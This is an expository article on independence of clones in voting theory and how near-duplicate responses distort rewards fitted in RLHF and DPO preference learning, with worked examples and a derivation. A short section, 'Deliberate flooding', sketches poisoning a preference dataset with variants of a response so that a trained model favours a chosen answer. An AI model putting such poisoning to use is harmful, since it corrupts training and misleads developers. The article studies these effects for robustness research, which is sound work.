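# Independence of clones and near-duplicate responses in preference learning

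## Preference learning and clones in voting

In preference learning, a stage in training language models, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and adjust the model toward the kind of response people chose. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a candidate nearly identical to one already on the ballot cannot change the winner, except from one of these near-identical candidates to another. This property is relevant to preference learning because preference learning, like an election, combines many people's judgments into one result, and because a language model that answers the same prompt several times will often give the same answer in slightly different words. If the repeats shift the result, the trained model depends in part on how many paraphrases of each answer happened to be in the comparisons.

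### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard version of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of a text and often follows instructions poorly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on good demonstrations to produce the reference policy. A policy is anything that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. Second, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy, has annotators choose between them, and uses their choices to fit a reward function, which gives every response a numerical score. Third, the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference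 policy.

Preference datasets use comparisons rather than marks out of ten or model answers mostly because comparisons are easier to collect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that people find it simpler to pick the better of two answers than to rank many answers or write an exemplary one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and drafts it, while the other advises the student to plead busyness and let the professor deal with it. The dataset records the prompt, both responses and the fact that the polite one was preferred, but not how much better it was.

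To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how people's choices depend on the scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical basis for a reward model. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

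$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to the same prompt, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has about a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Zeng and colleagues use an interpretation from the older literature on consumer and transport choices, in which the annotator perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

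The formula assigns one reward to each response and does not include the annotator's identity. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. The best-fitting gap in reward, before any penalty, is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 are unsure but lean slightly toward A, or 60 are certain of A and 40 are certain of B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, on this point. When annotators really disagree, fitting a reward also settles their disagreement, using a rule built into the fitting procedure whether or not anyone chose it.

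The procedure itself is regularised maximum likelihood. Out of all possible rewards, it picks those that minimise

$$-\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} r(y)^2,$$

where the first sum runs over the recorded comparisons, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser of each, and $\lambda$ sets the size of a penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty one could add the same constant to every reward and explain the data just as well, and a response that won all its comparisons would see its reward run off to infinity. With the penalty there is exactly one solution. In practice a neural network computes the reward from the text, so that it can also score responses no annotator has seen. Rafailov and colleagues describe a common construction: take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number.

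That leaves the policy. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. For each prompt, the training goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward function is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and a policy free to chase reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. If the training reaches its ideal optimum, the answer has a simple form:

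$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with rewards one unit apart. At $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up with 73% of their joint probability, and at $\beta = 5$ with more than 99%. So small errors in the reward need not stay small, a danger Halpern and colleagues stress. (The symbol $\beta$ follows their usage. In Rafailov's paper it stands for the reciprocal, the strength of the penalty.)

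Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without fitting a separate reward. The formula for $\pi^{*}$ can be rearranged to give a response's reward in terms of the ratio of its trained probability to its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the human choices.

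### What counts as a clone

Voting theorists worried about repeated candidates long before anyone sampled responses from a language model. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) starts with an election that the economist won at age 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

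Tideman defines a set of clones as a group of two or more candidates, but not the whole field, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the group or ties an outsider with a member. The whole field is excluded because it has no outsiders and would count as a set of clones in every election. Clones must be adjacent in every voter's ranking, but voters may disagree about which clone is better and may care strongly about the difference.

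*Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) explains why candidates who are adjacent on every ballot are called clones. If candidates are points in a space of attributes, and every voter sees two of them at the same point, no other candidate can come between those two on any ballot. But in a small field, two quite different candidates can also be adjacent on every ballot because no voter happened to hold the preferences that would separate them. An exact clone in preference learning is defined more narrowly, as a response with the same features as another, so that every annotator values the two equally.

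Independence of clones then has two halves. Strike one clone off the ballot and run the election again.

- A candidate outside the clone set wins the new election if and only if that candidate won the old one.
- The clone set wins or loses as one: some remaining clone wins the new election if and only if some clone won the old one.

Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone wins. If Michelle and Charlotte are clones and Michelle wins with both on the ballot, Charlotte should win when Michelle drops out, even if every voter prefers Michelle. Delemazure (2026) notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that a stronger axiom, composition consistency, also determines which clone must win.

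A stronger requirement would be that no losing candidate, clone or not, ever affects the result. No rule that decides two-candidate contests by majority can meet it. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, which can happen even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If a rule picks A, then removing B, who lost, leaves A facing C, and C wins. The same problem arises if the rule picks B or C. Zavist and Tideman therefore present independence of clones as a weaker form of this requirement. Only some practical rules meet it, which makes it useful for telling rules apart.

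### Cloning under plurality and under Borda

In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B and the other 40 prefer B, so A wins 60 to 40. Then A′, a clone of A, joins the race, and half of A's supporters like A′ slightly better. The count becomes 30 for A, 30 for A′ and 40 for B. B wins, although 60 voters still prefer both A and A′ to B. This violates both halves of the independence of clones condition, because adding a clone made the clone set lose and a candidate outside it win.

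The Borda count uses full rankings and gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then add B′, a clone of B that all five voters rank just below B. Three ballots now read A, B, B′ and two read B, B′, A, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

| Candidate | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
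|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B, and A would still beat either of the others three to two in a straight contest. B gained a point on all five ballots for being above B′, while A gained a point only on the three ballots that already ranked it above B.

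The same arithmetic looks more like preference learning when expressed as average win rates. A beats both B and B′ 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats B′, so adding this weaker near-duplicate raises B's average from 40% to 70%.

Cloning a candidate hurts that candidate's side under plurality and helps it under Borda. A candidate who wants to manipulate the election would therefore nominate a clone of his opponent under plurality, as the young Tideman did, and a slightly worse clone of himself under Borda.

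The Borda result depends on every voter ranking B′ below B. If the five voters could not tell B and B′ apart, and each ballot split the points for the two places they share, B and B′ would have 4.5 points each and A would win with 6. Even exact clones can change the winner under Borda, however, once the race has a third competitor. One of Tideman's examples has 48 voters and five candidates called v, w, x, y and z, with v and w as clones. With all five on the ballot, y wins, but removing w makes x win, even though neither clone wins in either case.

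The head-to-head margins explain the change of winner. Candidate y beats v and w by 14 votes each, while x loses to each of them by 18. Adding up a candidate's margins against all rivals gives the same order as the Borda count, so putting w on the ballot beside v counts y's margin of 14 and x's margin of −18 a second time. With w present the sums are 14 for y and −4 for x; without w they are 0 for y and 14 for x. Neither sum depends on how voters rank v against w, so adding w would still change the winner from x to y if every voter were indifferent between the two. For preference learning this is the more worrying example, because the copies need not differ in quality and the harm falls on responses that nobody copied.

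### Rules that pass

Most well-studied rules based on rankings fail the test, as plurality and Borda do. Delemazure names three notable exceptions.

Instant runoff, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of those ballots to its next surviving candidate. When a clone is eliminated, its votes go to another clone, so the group keeps its total. In the plurality example, either A or A′ is eliminated first, and the other beats B by 60 to 40. Tideman considers it a serious drawback that the rule can reject a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and that moving a candidate up on a ballot can make that candidate lose.

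Tideman's own proposal was Ranked Pairs. It goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted, and elects the candidate who ends up on top. In 1987 Tideman could show only that the rule was "almost always" independent of clones, because ties left some cases in doubt. Zavist and Tideman found a failure in an election with seven candidates and nine voters, where ten pairs were tied at the same margin and one candidate could win only if a clone of another candidate was on the ballot. They made the rule fully independent of clones by using one voter's ranking of the candidates to break every tie consistently.

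The Schulze method compares two candidates by chains of head-to-head victories, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. It elects the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, proves that the method satisfies independence of clones. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it, with over four million members in total.

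All three guarantees apply only to perfect clones. Delemazure shows that candidates who are almost clones can still change the result under each of these rules.

### Annotators as voters

Procaccia and colleagues describe preference learning as an election in which the annotators are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and the algorithm that turns comparisons into a reward is the voting rule. They mention that the candidates could instead be, for instance, question-answer pairs or the language models that wrote the answers. For a single prompt, responses are the natural candidates.

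The analogy with voting is imperfect in ways that matter for clones. A voter in Tideman's elections ranks every candidate, but an annotator typically sees only two responses at a time, from a set that may be much larger. So nobody can check from the ballots whether two responses are always ranked next to each other, and similarity has to be tested another way. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Their example of a near-duplicate is a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym.

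Voting and preference learning also differ in their output. An election needs a winner, whereas a reward function scores every response, and policy training uses all the scores. Adding a near-duplicate could leave the top response in place but still change the score gaps below it, so the formal requirement for learned rewards is that the scores stay stable, not just the winner.

Candidates also arise differently in preference learning than in elections. Running for office takes effort, and a ballot has room for only so many names. In preference learning, the candidates are responses to a prompt, and any number of them can be sampled. Because the model that generates them favours certain answers and phrasings, clones can appear without anyone adding them strategically.

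In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) named independence of clones as a desirable property in this setting, and Procaccia and colleagues credit them with it. The paper draws on a workshop held in Berkeley in December 2023 and reviews which concepts from voting theory are worth applying to the training of AI systems. Its example is a group choosing where to have dinner. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one with 52% of the vote, but if the Chinese restaurant's two floors are counted as separate options, each gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues concede that restaurants are rarely clones of one another, but they think the property is important here because chatbot responses may quite commonly be very similar.

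Conitzer and colleagues add that the Borda count, which some standard approaches to RLHF use implicitly, "badly violates" independence of clones. If that comparison is right, the danger in a learned reward is more the distorted averages of the Borda elections than the split vote of the restaurant story. They argue all this from voting theory, and did not measure how often sampled responses repeat one another or train a reward with and without the repeats.

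## How near-duplicate responses enter preference datasets

How much near-duplicate responses matter depends on how developers collect responses, because the collection method determines the comparison distribution, which is the probability that each response appears in a comparison.

Suppose a model asked for a day trip from London recommends Brighton in 60% of its responses, Oxford in 20% and Bath in 20%, worded a little differently each time. A developer who pairs responses at random will compare an Oxford response with a Brighton one 60% of the time, a Bath one 20% of the time, and another Oxford one 20% of the time. Oxford's average win rate then depends three times as much on how it does against Brighton as on how it does against Bath. If the developer had shown one response per town, Brighton and Bath would have counted equally. The annotators' preferences among the towns are the same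 in both cases, but the fitted reward differs because it follows the average win rates.

Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can often find exact copies and merge them before training. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with, since someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to merge them.

### Ways of sampling responses

The simplest method is to sample the same model several times at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The comparison distribution is then the model's own output distribution, as in the London example. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes the usual pair of responses as coming from one model under different settings or from two different models.

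Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used several methods in turn when they built Anthropic's early dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. They picked the more helpful response or, in a separate set of conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The data came in three batches:

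- The base batch used a single model with 52 billion parameters, which the team had trained to act as if it had just read examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. It has about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- For the next batch, the same model wrote a number of responses, most often 16, and a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the base batch chose among them. This gave 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.
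- The last batch came from models that had already been through RLHF, which the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks. It has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

Choosing the best of 16 responses can greatly change which answers appear in the comparisons. The model recommends Bath only 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 16 responses recommends it is about 97%. If the preference model scored every Bath response above every other, the chosen response would recommend Bath that often. Selection can therefore turn a minority answer into the most repeated one, and which answer it promotes depends on the earlier comparisons.

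Sampling new responses from the policy in each round creates a similar loop. Suppose the reward puts Brighton one unit above the other two towns, and each round's policy is the reference policy for the next. At $\beta = 1$, Brighton's share of the responses goes from 60% to 80% after one round and 92% after two. By then, about 84% of random pairs would contain two Brighton responses. Bai and colleagues still had a good reason to resample, because the newer models gave better responses and the reward had to be trained on responses of that quality.

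In the last phase they also ran several RLHF models side by side, partly to compare them and partly in the hope of getting more varied data. The models were versions from one family and differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on. Mixing them averages their output distributions, so if each recommends Brighton about 60% of the time, the mixture does too.

The same is true of a pool of unrelated models, though their answers will probably differ more. PRISM, a 2024 dataset built to capture the views of a varied group of people, used such a pool. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the opening responses in each PRISM conversation came from 21 models, sampled independently at temperature one. In later turns, all the responses were repeated samples from whichever model the person had preferred at the start.

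Developers can also create variants by having a model paraphrase existing responses. If every response gets the same number of paraphrases, the shares stay the same. Uneven paraphrasing changes them. For example, if each Oxford response gets one paraphrase and the rest get none, Oxford's share rises from 20% to 33% and Brighton's falls from 60% to 50%.

Ranking several responses at once can multiply the effect of a near-duplicate. In a practice that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as common, labellers rank more than two responses to a prompt, and the developer converts the ranking into pairs. The usual reference for this practice is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. A ranking of $k$ responses gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. For example, if two responses recommend Brighton, one Oxford and one Bath, the ranking gives six pairs. One pair compares the two Brighton responses, and Oxford and Bath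 are each compared with Brighton in two of their three pairs.

Pairs from one model are also harder to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human's, but only about 65% of the time when both were high-temperature samples from one trained policy. Guessing would give 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that its labellers agreed about 73% of the time over a wide range of tasks. The 65% could mean that half of the same-policy pairs were indistinguishable and the rest easy, or that nearly all were somewhat difficult. Only the first would suggest many near-duplicates, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

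### How alike model responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct measurement of how similar models' responses are. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times each, at temperature 1.0. The researchers then compared the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between two responses was above 0.8. Responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

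Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with the average similarity between two models' responses ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A developer who pools responses from several models to avoid near-duplicates may therefore still get many of them.

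Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced Jiang and colleagues' main number with 15 newer models, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model. They disagree with Jiang and colleagues about what it means, because the random pairs used for comparison usually answer different requests and so have little in common. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Using the earlier study's responses, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs. Depending on how they sorted responses into ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues now say in their paper that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale and are not a matched baseline.

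Answering the same request therefore explains much of the high similarity, but not all of it. Ordinary same-request pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. An embedding score of 0.8 is still weak evidence that two responses are near-duplicates.

For preference learning, a better measure is how often each idea appears, and by that measure the two teams' data are more alike than their conclusions. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time form two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each response and label what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 responses and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses that Jiang's team had shared with them, where weaving made up only 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there is one dominant idea with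 many rare ones around it, which would make candidate sets more lopsided than two groups would. Of their own responses that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two random draws would both be river metaphors about 72% of the time.

This example is close to a worst case, since "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Two responses can share a metaphor without being near-duplicates in the strict sense, because one may be much better written and annotators may clearly prefer it.

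Schaeffer and colleagues also object that nobody has measured how varied people's own responses to these requests would be. They started to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers sent in. The missing comparison matters a great deal for Jiang's worry that AI narrows human creativity, but much less for preference learning. If 85% of the candidates are river metaphors, the rarer metaphors will mostly be compared with river metaphors, whether or not people would have written river metaphors just as often.

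Jiang and colleagues also collected human judgments on 50 of the requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs. Reward models matched the human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. Those responses could differ greatly in content, so this result isn't specific to near-duplicates. Testing whether people value near-duplicates almost equally would similarly require many people to judge the same pair. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Anthropic dataset and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

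### Negatively correlated sampling

Similar candidates can give one answer too much weight in the averages, as in the London example, or leave an answer out, so that annotators never get to choose it. Zhang and colleagues studied the second problem by comparing what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

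About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 everyday prompts. Every prompt came with three responses that the researchers had chosen to span one of the value dimensions, plus the default response from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. People's choices spread widely over both dimensions in all five countries. The English responses of 21 models nearly all fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of the human scores.

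The survey itself had a near-duplicate problem. Llama's default response usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so people often had two options on that side and one on the other. The main analysis excludes every case where someone picked the default, which ranged from 35% of choices in India to 61% in the United States. Including those cases shifts people's scores toward self-expression, though a wide spread remains. The 41% is therefore best read as a comparison with what people chose among the hand-picked responses, not as evidence that most people disliked what the models offered.

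Turning up the temperature is no reliable cure. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses, since more random words need not add up to a different point of view. They propose negatively correlated sampling instead, meaning that one kind of response in a candidate set makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a change of instructions:

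1. The developer asks the model once for the whole candidate set, instead of sampling it several times independently. The key instruction is to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes the responses one after another in a single output, with a marker before each. It has the earlier responses in front of it as it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them.
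3. The developer splits the output at the markers and shows the pieces to the annotator as separate candidates. For this to work each response has to make sense alone, so the instructions for the final dataset forbid references to the other responses and openings that announce a perspective.

Averaged over the models, a set of four independently sampled candidates included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Negatively correlated sampling raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the instructions never named the four values.

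Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps training by building three datasets that used the prompts from PRISM and differed only in the source of the candidate responses. A GPT-4o judge picked the response closest to a target value, and they trained models on its choices. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after direct preference optimisation, beat the version from before this training on the target value. A result of 50% means no improvement.

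| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the new instructions did better than 21 models without them. The gains held for every method and value except survival values when the small model only saw ten examples in its prompt, where the 21-model data gave 49% and the negatively correlated data 43%. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as holding in every case. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, and it agreed with human labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Since it treated all three datasets alike, its errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

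The experiment shows that a model can't learn a preference from candidates that don't differ on it, but it doesn't test whether extra copies of one answer distort the reward for the others. Negatively correlated sampling should also reduce any such distortion, because it makes each answer's share of the candidates more equal. In the London example, a request for four different suggestions would probably produce Brighton once, however often the model recommends it by default. But which differences count depends on the instruction. If asked for diverse values, the model could recommend Brighton four times for four different reasons.

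Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, collected in two waves during 2025. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the candidate responses. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response, and in later turns among four negatively correlated ones. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

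### Filtering and deduplication

Bai and colleagues filtered Anthropic's data by strength of preference. They kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, which also removed ties. This filter would remove many near-duplicate pairs, because people have little reason to strongly prefer one response over the other. But it removes near-duplicates only when they are compared with each other. If it removed every pair of responses that recommend the same town, Oxford would still be compared with Brighton three times as often as with Bath (75% of its remaining comparisons versus 25%).

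A similarity filter can remove near-duplicate candidates directly. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models match the preferences of different online communities, uses Reddit comments as candidates. It first removes near-duplicates, then builds a pool by repeatedly adding comments that are close to the request but far from those already in the pool. Each final set mixes popular and unpopular comments and different emotional tones, and excludes any candidate with a similarity of 0.8 or more to another in the set.

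People wrote these comments, so a cutoff that suits them may not suit model responses. In Schaeffer and colleagues' results, a cutoff of 0.8 would treat 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas as duplicates. *CommunityBench* uses a different embedding model, Sentence-BERT, so its 0.8 cutoff isn't directly comparable. A developer deduplicating model responses would have to check the cutoff against human or model judgments of what the responses say, probably for each kind of prompt.

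However, the way pairs are chosen for labelling can also favour near-duplicates. Labels are expensive, so researchers try to pick the pairs that teach the reward model most. Zhao and Jun argue that these are pairs whose rewards are nearly tied, because it takes more labels to be sure which response is better when the two are close. Their ideal allocation divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward gap, so a pair with a tiny gap gets many labels. Two very different responses can be nearly tied, and labels on those are worth the money. But near-duplicates are nearly tied too, and labels on them reveal little beyond a preference for one wording. Exact clones fall outside the theory, because Zhao and Jun assume that every pair has some gap.

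*RLHF Deciphered* notes that labellers can spend a long time on a single prompt when the responses are nearly the same. A developer who uses Zhao and Jun's method to select pairs would therefore be wise to remove near-duplicates first.

### Deliberate flooding

The repeats described so far are accidents of sampling, but someone could also add repeats on purpose. The abstract of the published version of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives "adversarial manipulation or inadvertent repetition" as the reasons a dataset may be unbalanced. The January 2025 preprint by Procaccia and colleagues mentions manipulation only briefly, in the introduction, and neither version describes an actual attack.

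Tideman's five-candidate election, in which a second copy of a losing candidate changed the winner, suggests how a deliberate attack on a preference dataset might work. Someone who wanted a model to favour a certain response could add many variants of another response, chosen because the favoured response beats it easily and the main rival doesn't. Annotators would still label every comparison honestly, so checks on annotator quality wouldn't detect the attack.

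An attacker needs a way to add responses. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts but the models wrote the responses, so a dishonest worker could have flooded the data with similar questions more easily than with similar answers. Datasets built from public forums are more exposed, since anyone can post the same opinion 20 times in different words. Procaccia and colleagues also give a more everyday reason to want a training method that near-duplicates don't affect, which is that developers would otherwise have to check each new batch of data against everything they already have.

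### How common near-duplicates are in practice

Procaccia and colleagues leave the question of how often clones occur to further research. They built the dataset for their own experiment to show that clones can cause trouble, and they say it implies nothing about how common clones are. The measurements by Jiang, Schaeffer and Zhang are the nearest substitute, but they come from fresh samples, mostly on open-ended or value-laden prompts, and they measure similarity, ideas or values. An audit of a major preference dataset would instead have to count how many of the responses that annotators compared were so similar that people valued them almost equally. It would also have to count across similar prompts. In data like Anthropic's, each response is new and is compared with only one other, so the repeats are spread over many conversations and a search within single prompts would miss most of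 them.

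## How near-duplicates change a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons

The standard fit gives each response a single reward, which has to summarise how that response does against all the others. The reward therefore depends on which responses it is compared with, and near-duplicates change it by making one kind of response more common in those comparisons. How much the reward changes depends on how annotators disagree and on whether the near-duplicates increase an answer's share of the comparisons.

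### What a stable reward would require

Procaccia and colleagues begin with exact clones, which are responses with the same features as one already in the candidate set. A method has exact independence of clones if adding a clone leaves every existing response's reward unchanged and gives the clone the same reward as the original. The requirement applies only to representative data, in which each response's recorded win rate against each other response equals its true win rate among the annotators. Without this condition the requirement would be too strict, because when comparisons are few, those involving a clone also provide new evidence about the original, which a sensible method should use.

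Merging exact copies, by pooling their comparisons before fitting, is enough to make the standard fit satisfy exact independence. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues define a broader requirement, robustness to approximate clones. Choose a candidate set $\mathcal{M}$ and a tolerance $\delta > 0$, however small. There must be a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever a new response $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

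$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } y \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward learned without the near-duplicate $x'$, and $r'$ is the reward learned with it, both from representative data. In words, $x'$ gets almost the same reward as the original, and adding it changes the reward of each existing response by at most $\delta$.

This demand is reasonable only if annotators value similar responses similarly. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator's true reward is Lipschitz continuous, so two responses at distance $d$ differ in reward by at most $Kd$, with the same constant $K$ for everyone. The slope of the logistic curve is at most ¼, so the two responses' probabilities of being preferred to any third response differ by at most $Kd/4$, which is five percentage points when $K = 2$ and $d = 0.1$. The assumption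 is most likely to fail where a tiny edit changes the meaning. For example, two answers about a medicine could have almost the same embedding but differ in one digit of the dose, and an annotator who noticed the digit would not value them equally.

Pooling can't meet the broader requirement. If the developer pools only identical responses, a copy with one synonym changed stays separate and moves the rewards almost as much as an unpooled exact copy would. Pooling all responses within a similarity cutoff also fails. Suppose $x$ and $z$ fall just within the cutoff, so their pooled record weights them equally. Adding $x'$, almost identical to $x$, changes the weights to about two-thirds $x$ and one-third $z$. If annotators value $x$ and $z$ differently, the pooled reward shifts, and the shift doesn't shrink as $x'$ gets closer to $x$. The requirement must hold for every $\delta$, so it fails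 when $\delta$ is smaller than this shift.

In this definition, $\varepsilon$ may depend on the candidate set as well as on $\delta$. Halpern and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with this work, use a stricter version that requires a single $\varepsilon$ for each $\delta$ to work for every finite candidate set. Under the weaker version, the allowed distance can shrink as a set becomes more crowded, so there may be no single distance that is safe for all prompts. The standard fit fails both versions, because even an exact clone, at distance zero, can change the fitted reward. The difference matters for the weighted repair, because $\varepsilon$ is chosen in its proof after the candidate set is known.

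Neither version specifies which rewards are correct. A natural target would be the average of the annotators' true rewards, but no method can recover that from comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with pairs of populations that make the same choices. In one, everyone values response B more than A by 0.69, so A wins a third of the time. In the other, half the annotators value B more by 6.91 and half value A more by 0.69. A still wins a third of the time, but the average gap in favour of B is 3.11. More extreme populations can make the difference between the two averages arbitrarily large.

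### Why the fit follows average win rates

To see where the standard fit goes wrong, take one prompt, unlimited data, and no limit on what reward each response can get. Let $q(y)$ be the comparison distribution, and let $p(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, with ½ for a response against itself. Leaving out the penalty for now, the fit minimises

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

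Each pair contributes two terms that involve $r(y)$, one for the times $y$ wins and one for the times it loses. Differentiating both and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = q(y) \sum_{z} q(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - p(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response that appears in the comparisons, and so

$$\sum_z q(z)\,p(y \succ z) \;=\; \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

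The left side is the average win rate of $y$, also called its Borda score. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$. The two averages must match for each response, but the predicted win rate for every individual pair can differ from the actual one as long as the errors cancel for each response.

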